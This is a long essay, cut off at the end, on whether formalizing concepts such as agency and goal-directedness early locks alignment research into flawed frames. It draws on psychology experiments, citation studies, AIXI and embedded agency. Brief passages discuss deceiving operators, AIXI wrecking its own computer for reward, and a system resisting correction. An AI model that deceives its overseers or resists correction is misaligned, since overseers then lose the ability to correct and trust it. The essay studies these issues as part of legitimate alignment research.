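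If this kind of substitution is common, we would expect people who define a concept to prove many things about the definition but seldom compare it with the original cases, and most of the damaging counterexamples to come from others. Shimi's case fits this, but one critic was enough to change his mind. Other researchers didn't have to use his formulas either. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) presents a different measure, adapted from a method for inferring a system's goals from its behavior. A definition with only one user is easy to abandon, so attachment to a definition probably can't produce lasting lock-in by itself.

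Shimi advises distrusting the feeling of certainty that a clean formula gives. He suggests assuming that the formula is wrong and looking for where it fails. He tested a later version of his own formula by searching for cases where it barely distinguished a goal from its opposite.

### Judging a definition by mathematical standards

Even people who aren't attached to a formula can judge it by the wrong standards. Mathematicians often admire sophisticated machinery, elegance and generality, but Shimi argues that none of these shows that a definition fits its concept.

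In his experience, clarifying a concept mostly requires graphs, probability distributions and a little geometry and analysis. He thinks infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision whose developers used much more advanced mathematics, may be an exception. Advanced mathematics can also help people study a definition they already have. Number theorists, for example, use complex analysis to prove simple statements about whole numbers. An elegant model that leaves out an important detail may be a useful simplification, but its users have to remember what is missing. If Euclidean space covers every case that matters, there is little point in working out the result for all topological spaces.

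Researchers will therefore probably choose a beautiful definition that doesn't fit the concept over a clumsy one that does, and people without advanced mathematics will probably stay away. Shimi reports something like the second effect, with newcomers coming to believe they need heavy mathematics when undergraduate material would usually be enough. Some of the people who stay away might have been good at noticing where a formula fails to capture the concept.

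Shimi gives people trained in philosophy, or in social sciences other than economics, the opposite advice. He thinks they should formalize more, starting by playing with simple models, because formalization is rare or unpopular in their fields. Their suspicion of formulas already protects them from some of the mistakes he warns about. If he is right, the danger depends on who is formalizing, and people with different training should treat the same definition differently.

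### Concepts that have to change together

A careful person might avoid both of these faults but would still face the obstacles that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2023) describes in *A Hermeneutic Net for Agency*. One of his examples is corrigibility. He finds compelling an informal account in which a corrigible AI believes that it is flawed and that its ways of correcting its flaws are also flawed. A utility function recovers only some of the behavior one would want from such a system, and the other technical replacements he considers each leave out something different.

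Suppose a researcher tries to improve the concept by requiring that certain sentences come out true, such as "a corrigible agent doesn't optimize to deceive the operators". To apply this test, she has to know what counts as optimizing, deceiving and being an operator. If optimizing means steering the world into a small set of possible worlds, she also needs an account of the world. That account has to include the agent's own thinking, because the agent could deceive an operator who reads its internals. Soon she is questioning everything at once. If this is typical, people will often begin ambitious revisions, then give up and return to the concepts they had.

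People can also avoid a revision by stretching the concepts they already have. In Newcomb's problem, a player may take a closed box alone or together with an open box that holds $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A standard argument for taking both is that the contents are already fixed, so the open box can only add money. Yet players who take only the closed box usually leave with $1 million, while players who take both usually leave with $1,000.

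Benson-Tilsen speculates that a newer theory of rational choice grew partly out of taking this result seriously. More often, he says, people remark that the case is weird and move on, add a patch to the old theory, or call the problem incoherent. That settles the immediate question for them, so they feel no need for a new concept. A frame with a serious gap will therefore probably collect exceptions and patches while its users feel little pressure to replace it. Philosophers who defend taking both boxes would say there is no gap here, so it can be hard to tell whether a concept is sound or has been stretched too far.

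Benson-Tilsen also argues that if every question about what an AI should do relies on the word "values", and people have examined only some aspects of that idea, then all the answers will neglect the same aspects. Suppose that five research programs each have a 50% chance of failing. The chance that all five fail is 1 in 32 if they fail independently, but 1 in 2 if they fail only when a concept they share is faulty. A field with many programs could therefore have much less protection than it seems to have. One sign of this would be that programs that look quite different fail on the same kind of case.

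He also conjectures that moving to some better sets of concepts requires changing several concepts together, because changing only one or two makes matters worse. He compares this to a climbing move in which the climber takes most limbs off the wall and must then find several holds at once.

A toy model illustrates this. It has three linked concepts, such as "agent", "goal" and "world", each with an old version and a new one. Each combination of versions gets a score for how useful the whole scheme is. The model is not Benson-Tilsen's, and its numbers are invented.

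| Number of new concepts | Number of such schemes | Score of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 |

A researcher starts with the old scheme, which scores 5, and keeps a change only if it raises the score. Each of the three possible changes lowers the score to 4, so she rejects them all and never leaves the old scheme. If a colleague tells her that "goal" is a bad concept, she can truthfully answer that she tried replacing it and got worse results.

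She could instead try every scheme, since there are only $2^3 = 8$ of them. But with ten concepts and three versions of each, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ schemes, and testing one a week would take more than 1,100 years. Even if she knew that exactly three of the ten had to change, she would have $\binom{10}{3} \times 2^3 = 960$ combinations to test, about 18 years of work. So she needs some idea of which concepts belong together. Benson-Tilsen proposes analyzing all the relevant concepts at once, though he calls this approach untested.

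One reader of Benson-Tilsen's essay preferred to question only the most confusing concepts on its list, such as agency and value. The reader would take as given the many concepts that belong to established fields such as logic, probability and computer science. In the toy model, taking six of the ten concepts as given leaves $3^4 = 81$ schemes, which is manageable. But the reader conceded that the established theories are probably not final. If one of those six concepts also needs to change, the best scheme isn't among the 81.

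The toy model shows that people could get stuck without being vain or careless, but it can't show that real concepts behave this way. If one new concept raised the score to 6 and two raised it to 7, changing them one at a time would work. Researchers can also cross a valley by putting up with a worse scheme for a while. Benson-Tilsen grants that science works and that people can sometimes go the long way around a valley one step at a time, but he argues that this may take too long.

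### What happens in a whole field

A new scheme that is worse than the old one is harder to tolerate when no one else has switched. A researcher who redefines "agent" can't rely on her colleagues' theorems without rechecking them, and they can't easily use hers. *Definitions Definitions Do We Need Them* points out that definitions influence which theorems people try to prove, so she may also find that few of her colleagues care about her questions.

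The best-known account of how fields hold on to their frames is *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962). Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for the shared theory, methods and model solutions that guide a scientific community. Scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving problems within the paradigm. Kuhn says that a paradigm has to seem better than its competitors to win acceptance, but that it never explains all the facts, so there are always anomalies, observations it doesn't account for. In the chapter *The Response to Crisis*, he says that even severe and prolonged anomalies don't lead scientists to renounce the paradigm. They may lose faith in it and begin to consider alternatives, but they don't treat the anomalies as counterexamples.

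Keeping a theory when observations don't fit it isn't always a mistake. By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was not moving quite as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that spot. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, he proposed another planet, Vulcan, and astronomers spent decades looking for it. Vulcan doesn't exist, and Einstein explained Mercury's motion in 1915 by replacing Newton's theory of gravity. In 1860, it would have been hard to tell that keeping Newton's theory, which had led to the discovery of Neptune, would delay the explanation of Mercury's motion for decades.

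People who study agency disagree about which stage of Kuhn's account of science their field has reached. *We are confused about agency* denies that the field still lacks a first paradigm, because economics, statistics, game theory and other fields have a large literature on agency that shares many powerful concepts. An objector accepts that expected utility maximization is a paradigm but says that it has built up anomalies. In the same discussion, Benson-Tilsen brought up Linnaeus, whose system let biologists classify every species. A biologist would have been right to call this a big advance, but might not have imagined that later insights would make what was known then look impoverished.

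The essayist suspects that today's understanding of agency is more formal, complete and unified than biology was in 1800. If early definitions can become hard to change, formality is weak evidence of maturity, because a field that had settled on the wrong definitions would also look formal.

Leaving a paradigm might be easier than Kuhn's word "revolution" suggests. He noted that nothing in the logic of science forces a new theory to conflict with an old one. The objector expects a good theory of agents with limited computing power to turn into the existing theory as the limit disappears, so people could keep expected utility as a special case. The essayist replied that such a theory would have to meet this condition, but that this gives no reason to think the theory exists. Newton's mechanics also survives as a special case of Einstein's, but physicists still had to change their basic ideas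 about space and time.

Nate Soares argues that flawed frames can be useful, because technical fields often advance by building on concepts that are subtly bad. This work gives the next generation enough technical machinery to grasp the problem, and they are young enough to look at it in a new way and invent better concepts. He thinks that analysis, quantum physics and the mathematical study of mathematics developed this way. He also cites Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. If this is right, new frames should come mainly from newcomers, and hiring more people should do little to make them arrive sooner.

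This kind of lock-in is temporary but slow to escape, which matters if very capable AI is close. Thousands of people can work in parallel to observe how current systems behave, but they can't do the same with reframings if each one depends on the last. In Soares's illustration, the sequential work takes 25 years, and AI with general abilities is 26 years away. Any research that brings such AI two years closer leaves too little time, even if it completes 900 years' worth of work that could be divided among people. If alignment needs three rounds of replacing its concepts, he doubts that any number of researchers could fit them into five years. Over 25 years, each round would get a little over eight years, which he still considers fast.

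Someone who wants a ballpark account first could argue that the first frame needs to be roughly right because there may be time for only one round. A proponent of early formalization could reply that the next generation understands the problem only because the previous one built something, so delaying the building also delays the correction. This reply is closer to the process Soares describes, but that process depends on having a next generation, and a field that is short of time may not have one.

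### How much of this is due to mathematics?

Much of this argument would apply in a field with no equations. Benson-Tilsen's example of correlated failure concerns the informal idea of values, before anyone has written a formula for it. He also invents a dialogue, again without mathematics, in which one character hopes to make AI safe by making it honest. Honesty seems attractive because it is comprehensive. An honest AI would report from the same viewpoint it uses to plan, and so would reveal what its plans aim at. Asked how to build this, the character proposes a separate system that learns to read facts from the AI's internals, such as where the cheese is in a maze. This is a reasonable project, but the system could miss ideas that nobody knew how to train it to recognize. The character hasn't noticed that his proposal lacks the comprehensiveness that made honesty attractive.

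Informal assumptions can also be harder to see. Someone who tries to imagine being a bat will probably picture a three-dimensional scene. Bats may well think in three dimensions, but the person took the idea from his own mind without deciding to. Benson-Tilsen thinks people do the same with artificial minds, for example when they ask what an alien agent wants without asking in what manner it wants.

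Explicit definitions are easier to attack, as the example of the special primes showed. Wentworth exposed a fault in Shimi's formula with one observation about adding a constant. In the same discussion under *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, another commenter attacked the alignment researcher Rohin Shah's informal notion of goal-directedness. He complained that people were putting so much pressure on the term that its meaning had collapsed, and called this a linguistic form of Goodhart's law. He and Shimi then disagreed about what Shah had meant, and they did not resolve the disagreement in the thread. This is only one discussion, but it went the way that people who formalize early would expect.

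Kuhn also gives some support to people who favor early definitions. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* he wrote that "truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion", and that people usually notice something new only if they know precisely what to expect. For example, the unexplained part of Mercury's motion is about a hundredth of a degree per century, and astronomers could see it as a problem only because Newton's theory gave them an exact prediction.

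But people can also apply an exact formula loosely. Shah argued that one can describe any system as maximizing some utility function. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximizes a function that assigns 1 to the exact sequence of twitches it makes and 0 to everything else. Because this kind of description fits all behavior, no behavior can count against it, however precise the mathematics is.

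Definitions in words may be even worse than mathematical ones. In *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?* (2024), Wentworth says that a definition in nonmathematical writing is probably a mistake and that a few examples would serve better. He says this applies doubly to people who think defining their terms makes them rigorous when they aren't doing any mathematics. They have committed to a wording and can't derive theorems that might show them it was wrong.

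Some of the danger does seem specific to mathematics. Mathematical training brings the habit of judging a definition by its elegance or generality, and much of the security that drew Shimi to formulas. He doesn't expect drawings to have the same pull. Advanced mathematics also takes years to learn, which limits who can criticize a definition that uses it.

Exact definitions probably also deepen the valley in the toy model. A researcher with loose concepts can change what she means by "agent" and let her idea of a goal shift a little to suit it. If theorems connect exact definitions of the two, changing one breaks the proofs, and the new scheme immediately looks worse. But she can see from the broken proofs which other definitions to change, whereas with loose concepts she might never notice that they no longer fit together.

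## Is there evidence that people and fields get stuck in their first frame?

Psychologists have repeatedly shown that people keep using a familiar method when a better one is available. The evidence about whole fields is less direct because it comes from counting who publishes and who cites whom, and the patterns have several possible explanations. None of the studies below compares a formal definition with an informal one, and none concerns alignment research.

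### A formula that hides a simpler one

In 1942, the American psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out water using jars of different sizes. Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, give one of his problems. Jar A holds 21 units, jar B holds 127 and jar C holds 3, and the goal is to get exactly 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice:

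$$127 - 21 - 3 - 3 = 100$$

Luchins gave people several problems in a row that the same formula, $B - A - 2C$, would solve. He then gave them a problem such as measuring out 22 units with jars A, B and C, which hold 18, 48 and 4. The formula still works, since $48 - 18 - 8 = 22$, but it's much easier to fill A and C and add them, since $18 + 4 = 22$.

According to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), people who had not done the earlier problems saw the short solution immediately, while those who had done them tended to use the long one. Psychologists call this tendency the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental attitude or set. Reusing the long solution isn't obviously a mistake, because a formula that has worked every time saves people the trouble of looking for another.

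The more worrying result came from problems the formula couldn't solve. If jars A, B and C hold 28, 76 and 3 and the goal is 25, the formula gives 42, but A minus C gives 25. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, report that many of Luchins's participants who had practiced the formula called a problem of this kind insoluble. A control group who saw only that problem solved it quickly.

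Practice, physical materials and warnings can all change how strong the effect is. Luchins had the impression that extra practice made no difference, but Crooks and McNeil later gave people 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems and found that flexibility fell steadily as the number rose. In the two experiments of *Einstellung defused*, participants who worked with real jars at a sink persisted with the old rule significantly less than those who worked on paper. A warning also helped. When Luchins told people "Don't be blind," more than half found the short solution.

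The practice result is consistent with the worry that researchers who spend years deriving theorems from one definition may get stuck in it, although forty jar problems are far less practice than a career. The experiments at the sink give some support to the idea of regularly returning to concrete cases. But a three-word warning can often break the mental set, so it is much weaker than the lock-in that critics of early formalization describe.

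### Chess players who thought they were looking elsewhere

Luchins's participants had only just learned their formula, so they might have been unusually dependent on it. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, showed a position to chess players with years of experience and asked for the shortest way to win. Every player quickly noticed a "smothered mate", a well-known sequence in which a knight attacks a king whose own pieces block its escape. This mate takes five moves, but a less familiar sequence wins in three.

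Players who failed to find the shorter win then saw almost the same position, with one black bishop moved to a square where it prevented the smothered mate but not the three-move win. The researchers also gave this second position to weaker players. The table lists the groups in order of skill and shows the percentage of each that found the three-move win.

| Skill level | Smothered mate possible | Smothered mate blocked |
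|---|---|---|
| International Master | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average) | not tested | 0% |

Bilalić and colleagues conclude that seeing the familiar solution reduced strong players to the level of players about three standard deviations weaker, or 600 points on the rating scale they used. Masters with the distraction did about as well as Class B players without it. The comparison between Candidate Masters and Class C players is less informative, because both groups scored zero and the researchers can't tell how far either was from succeeding. The groups were also probably small, since 63% and 13% are what 5 and 1 players out of 8 would give.

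In a second experiment, the researchers tracked the eye movements of Candidate Masters. After finding the smothered mate, the players said they were looking for a shorter win, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the first solution. None of them found the shorter win, although everyone in a separate group that saw only the blocked position did. So people can sincerely believe they are considering alternatives while still examining their first idea. If the same is true of researchers, a colleague's report that she looked for a better definition of "agent" and found none is weak evidence that none exists.

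The strongest players in the experiments resisted the familiar solution best, so expertise doesn't simply make people more rigid. All the players at Candidate Master level or above found the better solution once the familiar one was impossible, but those who had seen the first position took 78 seconds on average, compared with 37 seconds for similarly skilled players who had not.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested whether the quality of the familiar move matters. They gave 17 experts and 17 novices up to three minutes per problem. In one problem, a familiar-looking move was good but not the best. Eight experts and eight novices chose it, and their eyes stayed on that part of the board throughout. In three other problems, the familiar-looking move was a blunder. No expert chose it, and most novices avoided it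 too.

The familiar move was second-best in only one problem, and all the players saw that problem before the other three, so something specific to it could explain part of the difference. Still, the result suggests that people find a passable idea harder to abandon than a bad one. Researchers might therefore take longer to abandon a definition of agency that handles most cases fairly well than one with an obviously absurd implication.

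Luchins's participants are an exception, because many of them stayed stuck even when their formula failed. This is probably because they had practiced only one method for the jar problems, whereas chess experts know thousands of patterns and can fall back on another. A young field with a single formal theory could be in the same position as Luchins's participants.

### Designers who copy a flawed example

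Unlike chess and jar problems, much research has no best answer. David Jansson and Steven Smith studied more open-ended work in *Design Fixation* (1991). They asked designers to work alone on ideas for a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof disposable coffee cup. Some also saw a picture of an existing design, to which the researchers had deliberately added features that conflicted with the instructions. These designers tended to copy the bad features, even when told to avoid them.

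This looks closer to what critics fear from an early definition, since people adopted an example's faults along with its general idea. However, *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, an experiment with 16 engineering students, raises the question of whether designers conform to an example or just produce ideas that were likely anyway. If most people think of putting a lid on a coffee cup, a lid in both the example and the answer doesn't show that anyone copied. A comparison group that sees no example is therefore essential.

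Evidence on how to prevent fixation is mixed. In *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013) gave versions of the 1991 problems to 12 teams of master's students. Teams who learned about fixation beforehand copied significantly fewer features than the control teams ($p = 0.025$), but with so few teams the size of the benefit is uncertain. Perttula and Sipilä (2007) explicitly told people not to reproduce the examples and, like Jansson and Smith, found that the instruction didn't help. Perhaps learning how fixation happens helps more than being told to avoid it.

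### What outsiders publish after a leading scientist dies

Even if individuals get stuck, a field could escape through newcomers. Nate Soares cited Max Planck's remark that new truths win because their opponents eventually die. The economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

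They used software that groups articles by topic to find 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. The comparison is needed because activity in both groups was declining around the time of the death. As an invented example, outsiders' output might fall from 10 articles a year to 7 in a comparison subfield, but only to 7.6 in one whose leading scientist died. The estimated effect of the death would then be an 8.6% increase in outsiders' output.

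That effect applies to people who had never written a paper with the star. Publications by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields. Total output rose by about 5%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change.

The additional articles came mostly from newcomers to the subfield, who worked on its main topics but drew on research from elsewhere. Their articles were unusually influential. The number of articles by non-collaborators among the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter didn't clearly change.

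Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on a panel that reviewed grant applications, and another three had edited journals, so few could have used these positions to block rivals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were instead reluctant to challenge a famous figure. The increase was larger where the star had been more eminent. It also seemed larger in less coherent subfields, about 22% against 7% when coherence was measured by how closely the articles resembled one another, but the differences by coherence were not statistically significant. If this difference is real, a field whose members share a tight set of ideas is harder for outsiders to enter, as the lock-in argument predicts.

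The study is good evidence that prominent people affect which ideas get considered, but weaker evidence that fields are stuck in a mistaken frame. The newcomers' work usually didn't overturn the existing understanding. They also published no more in total than before, so some of the subfield's gain was a loss to other subjects. Earlier tests of Planck's remark had found little support for the idea that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices.

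In a 2015 version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long". By 2019 they were more cautious and said the overall effect on society was unclear. A leader who keeps outsiders away could even help a new field, because shared assumptions and methods let people build on each other's results. People who favor early formalization make a similar argument for shared definitions. The economists also warn against applying their numbers outside the life sciences, and suggest that fields in which people work alone or in very small groups may change more easily. Agent foundations probably resembles those fields more than it resembles the life sciences.

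### Large fields and their most-cited papers

A field might also keep its frame because researchers have too little time to consider another. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that when papers appear too quickly, readers and reviewers judge each one by its relation to work they already know, and new ideas compete for attention so that none builds up a following. They tested this on about 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects.

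One test used a rank correlation to measure how much the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers changes from one year to the next. A correlation of 1 means the order stays the same, and a correlation around 0 means this year's order gives no guide to next year's. The estimated correlation is 0.25 in a subject with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in a subject with 100,000.

They also counted papers that "disrupt" earlier work. A paper counts as disruptive if most later papers that cite it do not also cite the papers it was based on, as if it had replaced them. The estimated share of disruptive papers falls from 49% in a year with 1,000 papers to 27% with 10,000 and 13% with 100,000.

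Large fields also tend to be old, and an old field may have settled on its central papers because they are good. Chu and Evans can't rule this out, but their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* compares years within the same subject and allows for the passage of time. In that comparison, a tenfold increase in papers raises the rank correlation by about 0.09. A hundredfold increase would therefore raise it by about 0.18, compared with the 0.49 difference between the two estimates above. Size still seems to matter, but much less than those estimates suggest.

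A result in the same supplement counts against the importance of a *first* frame. A field's current size had an effect on authors' citation habits 16 to 30 times larger than its size when they entered. Scientists who entered when the field was small changed their habits along with everyone else as it grew, whereas they would have gone on citing more widely if they had kept the habits of their early training. Present conditions seem to keep attention on the famous papers more than early training does.

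Citations are also only a rough guide to how people think. The most-cited paper in molecular biology has been the same since 1982, and it describes a method for measuring the amount of protein in a sample. Biologists who cite it are using a convenient test, and Chu and Evans themselves say molecular biology could hardly be called stagnant. The disruption measure is also affected by the length of a paper's reference list. When the list is longer, later authors have more chances to cite one of the paper's sources, so the paper tends to look less disruptive.

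Early reactions to the study were fairly favorable. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) called the explanation a plausible hypothesis. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blogger agreed but made an exception for tools that a small laboratory can test for itself, such as deep learning and the gene-editing method CRISPR, which both spread quickly. He thought new theories had a much harder time catching on. A better definition of agency would be a theory, and no laboratory could quickly confirm it. But agent foundations is far too small a field to be held back by a flood of papers.

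### What a direct test would have to measure

The laboratory studies make it plausible that a researcher who has practiced one definition for years will see new problems in its terms. But they give no reason to blame mathematics in particular, because people became fixed on a pattern of chess pieces (the smothered mate) and a picture of a bicycle rack as well as on a formula (the jar rule).

A direct test could have participants look for information leaking from a device. One group would learn the correlation formula. A second would learn the same idea in words, as how reliably one quantity rises or falls when another does. A third would get no definition, to show whether having a first account does any harm. The first two groups would practice until they were equally good at spotting the leaks that correlation can detect. All three would then examine a device that leaks the square of a secret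 number, which correlation can miss entirely. *Idea fixation in design* is a partial model for this test, because it compares how different kinds of example, such as pictures and words, affect designers.

The researchers would have to measure how long people take to notice that their definition is failing separately from how long they then take to give it up. A formula might help people notice the failure sooner but make them slower to abandon the definition. Suppose people with the formula need two hours to notice the problem and six more to give up the formula, while people with the verbal account need five hours to notice and two more to give it up. The people with the formula would notice sooner but still finish an hour later. A study that measured only one of these times would favor one side of the dispute.

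What people do after noticing would also matter. They could add a patch, such as testing squares as well, or look for a different measure, and the researchers could try either one on leaks that nobody had seen before. The researchers should record which cases people examine instead of relying on what people report, since the chess players' reports were wrong.

Even a well-run experiment of this kind would last days, and its participants wouldn't have reputations built on the correlation formula. To study lock-in over years, someone could collect many concepts from different fields and record when people first defined each one, when a serious counterexample appeared and when most users moved on. But fields probably formalize the concepts that are easiest to formalize, so a simple comparison with informal concepts would be misleading. Azoulay and colleagues could use the deaths of scientists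 because their timing had little to do with the state of the subfield, but researchers studying definitions seldom have a similar event to use. A training program for alignment researchers could instead randomly assign newcomers to start with formal models of agents or with informal cases. Several years later, judges who didn't know the assignments could compare how often each group had revised its basic concepts, and whether the revisions were improvements.

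## Did the standard mathematical models of an agent mislead research?

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, is a good test of the lock-in argument because its definition is exact, its publication date is known, and critics largely agree that it leaves out the fact that a real agent is part of the world it acts on. If the definition misled researchers, we should find that they overlooked this omission for a long time, or that they noticed it and struggled to address it.

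### The equation, from right to left

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle $k$ it takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward $r_k$. The last cycle is $m$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the rule for choosing an action in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

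Each $q$ is a program that might be the environment, and $U$ is a universal computer, which can run any program. The condition under the last sum limits it to programs that would respond to the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$ with exactly the observations and rewards listed, both those AIXI has already received and possible future ones. A program of length $\ell(q)$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. AIXI learns by dropping every program that has made a wrong prediction.

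The square brackets hold the total reward from now until the end. Each $\sum$ to their left averages over what the environment might return, and each $\max$ reflects the assumption that AIXI will pick the best available action in that cycle. The two alternate because AIXI sees each response before it acts again. On the far left, $\arg\max$ gives the action with the highest average total.

Once someone has chosen the possible actions, the universal computer and the lifetime $m$, nothing else in the equation needs to be specified. Hutter therefore calls the theory complete, and contrasts it with frameworks that have gaps for later researchers to fill.

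The original paper, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), shows the line between agent and world most clearly. It describes them as two Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on tapes. They share two tapes, one carrying actions to the world and one carrying observations and rewards back. Each machine also has a working tape that the other can't reach. So the world can only send the agent observations and rewards, and can't alter its memory or the way it computes.

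### A robot that can wreck its own computer

Suppose AIXI controls a robot with ten cycles left. Working earns 0.5 per cycle, or 5 in total. The robot can instead pull a lever it has never touched, which drops a weight on the computer that runs AIXI. Say that only two programs fit its experience so far, although the real equation covers infinitely many. In one, pulling the lever brings a reward of 1 in every remaining cycle, and in the other it brings 0. If the first program is one bit shorter, it has twice the weight of the second, so the lever is worth $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 10 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0 \approx 6.7$ and AIXI pulls it. If the first program is one bit longer, the lever is worth about 3.3 and AIXI keeps working. Neither calculation includes the fact that the weight would fall on AIXI's own computer.

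A different program might stop producing output once AIXI pulls the lever, which looks more like death. Such a program never delivers a complete set of future observations and rewards, so it adds nothing to the sum, as if the whole future were worth 0. How AIXI values stopping then depends on where its designer set the zero point of the reward scale. If working gives a reward of 0.5 per cycle, ten cycles total 5, and stopping, at 0, is worse. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the same ten cycles total −5, and stopping is better. The same subtraction would not affect a choice between two futures of equal length.

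Even this program describes only an end to the observations, not damage to the computer that chooses the actions. Suppose instead that pulling the lever gives an immediate reward of 1 but damages the computer, so that from then on it can only send the signal "left". Turning right will later give a reward of 10 and turning left will give nothing, and AIXI predicts these rewards correctly. Because every later $\max$ still includes turning right, AIXI values pulling the lever at $1 + 10 = 11$ and leaving it alone at 10. It pulls the lever, turns left and ends up with 1. AIXI could in principle handle a broken wheel or camera by treating it as a change in what its actions bring about, but it can't treat damage to the computer this way because the model places the computer outside the environment.

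AIXI leaves itself out of the environments it considers, so it also leaves out any world that contains a second AIXI, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out. The usual guarantees about learning don't apply in such a world, because they assume that the true environment is among those the agent considers.

AIXI also has room to remember everything. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, observed that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can change it. They showed that in some environments such an agent must act truly at random to do as well as possible, which AIXI, with its perfect memory, never needs to do.

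### Emmy's four problems

Demski and Garrabrant contrast AIXI with Emmy, their agent who lives inside her world. They call agents like AIXI "dualistic" and say that dualistic assumptions appear throughout the best current theories of rational action. Their survey divides Emmy's difficulties into four areas.

The first, decision theory, is about what it means for Emmy to choose. Alexei's game is a function that turns button presses into pictures, so he can try each input in his head and pick the best. Emmy has no such function, because her choice is part of her world. Demski and Garrabrant write that nobody can yet say what optimization is in her case "without making major type errors". In programming, a type error is supplying the wrong kind of thing, such as a word where a sum needs a number. So they are objecting to the theory's basic concepts, because its central operation doesn't apply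 to Emmy.

Their best example is a program that can take either \$5 or \$10 and gets whatever it takes. The program has access to its own source code. Before choosing, it searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take 5, I get $x$, and if I take 10, I get $y$". If it finds one in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes 5, and otherwise it takes 10. Given enough time to search, the program takes 5, even though this procedure sounds foolproof.

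Let $P$ be the statement "if the program takes the \$5, it gets \$5, and if it takes the \$10, it gets \$0". Suppose there is a proof of $P$. The program will find it and take the \$5, which makes the first half of $P$ true. The second half is also true, because in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, and the program can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" can also prove $P$. The program therefore proves $P$ and takes the \$5. Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't obviously help. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action, which is 0 divided by 0 if the program assigns probability 0 to taking the \$10.

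The next area, embedded world-models, concerns how Emmy can learn without a full model of her world, whereas standard Bayesian reasoning starts with a collection of complete hypotheses and rules them out. She may also discover that her goal refers to things her improved picture of the world doesn't contain. Robust delegation, which includes corrigibility, is the problem of how Emmy can build a smarter successor, or improve herself, without losing her goals. Subsystem alignment concerns conflict among her parts. If Emmy wants to save the world and sets up a subsystem to raise money for that goal, the subsystem may propose plans that raise money but wreck the world.

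Demski and Garrabrant insist that these are all parts of one problem. For instance, Emmy can improve herself because she is made of parts. A world much bigger than she is might also contain copies of her, which would make it unclear where her inputs and outputs are. This fits Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's conjecture that some concepts can only be replaced together.

### A policy that never changes

A policy is a rule that maps everything an agent has seen to what it does next. AIXI's policy stays fixed even as its behavior changes with learning. Flint (2021), in *Pitfalls of the agent model*, argues that the agent model gets much of its power from assuming a fixed policy. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, researchers infer a person's values from their actions. If those values could change at every step, some sequence of values would fit almost any behavior.

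Flint argues that the model needs more than an extra rule by which some actions alter the policy. If every part of the policy can change, the basic theorems of reinforcement learning stop working, and so do older planning methods and the conclusions of the rational actor model in economics. This is a clear example of what is lost by leaving a frame. The assumption that actions leave the policy unchanged is easy to state and easy to recognize as false, since everyone knows that computers are physical objects, but a great deal of mathematics depends on it.

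Flint thinks the agent model works well for a program that plays Atari games and tolerably for a robot vacuum cleaner, but he worries about what people do when it is their only frame. He calls the most relevant of his twelve pitfalls the agency hand-off fallacy. A designer assumes that any powerful AI must contain an unchanging decision procedure, and so builds one that does. People must then hand over control at a single moment, so they either solve a wide range of philosophical and technical problems beforehand or release a system they can't be sure of.

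If Flint is right, part of the demand for exact definitions of values comes from the frame, because a system that people could keep adjusting wouldn't need a perfect target at the start. I would be careful not to overstate this, though.

A system could resist correction even if its policy changes, and the hand-over would then be real whatever model its designers had used. Flint's pitfalls are also imagined scenarios, not records of what designers have done.

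### What the repairs keep

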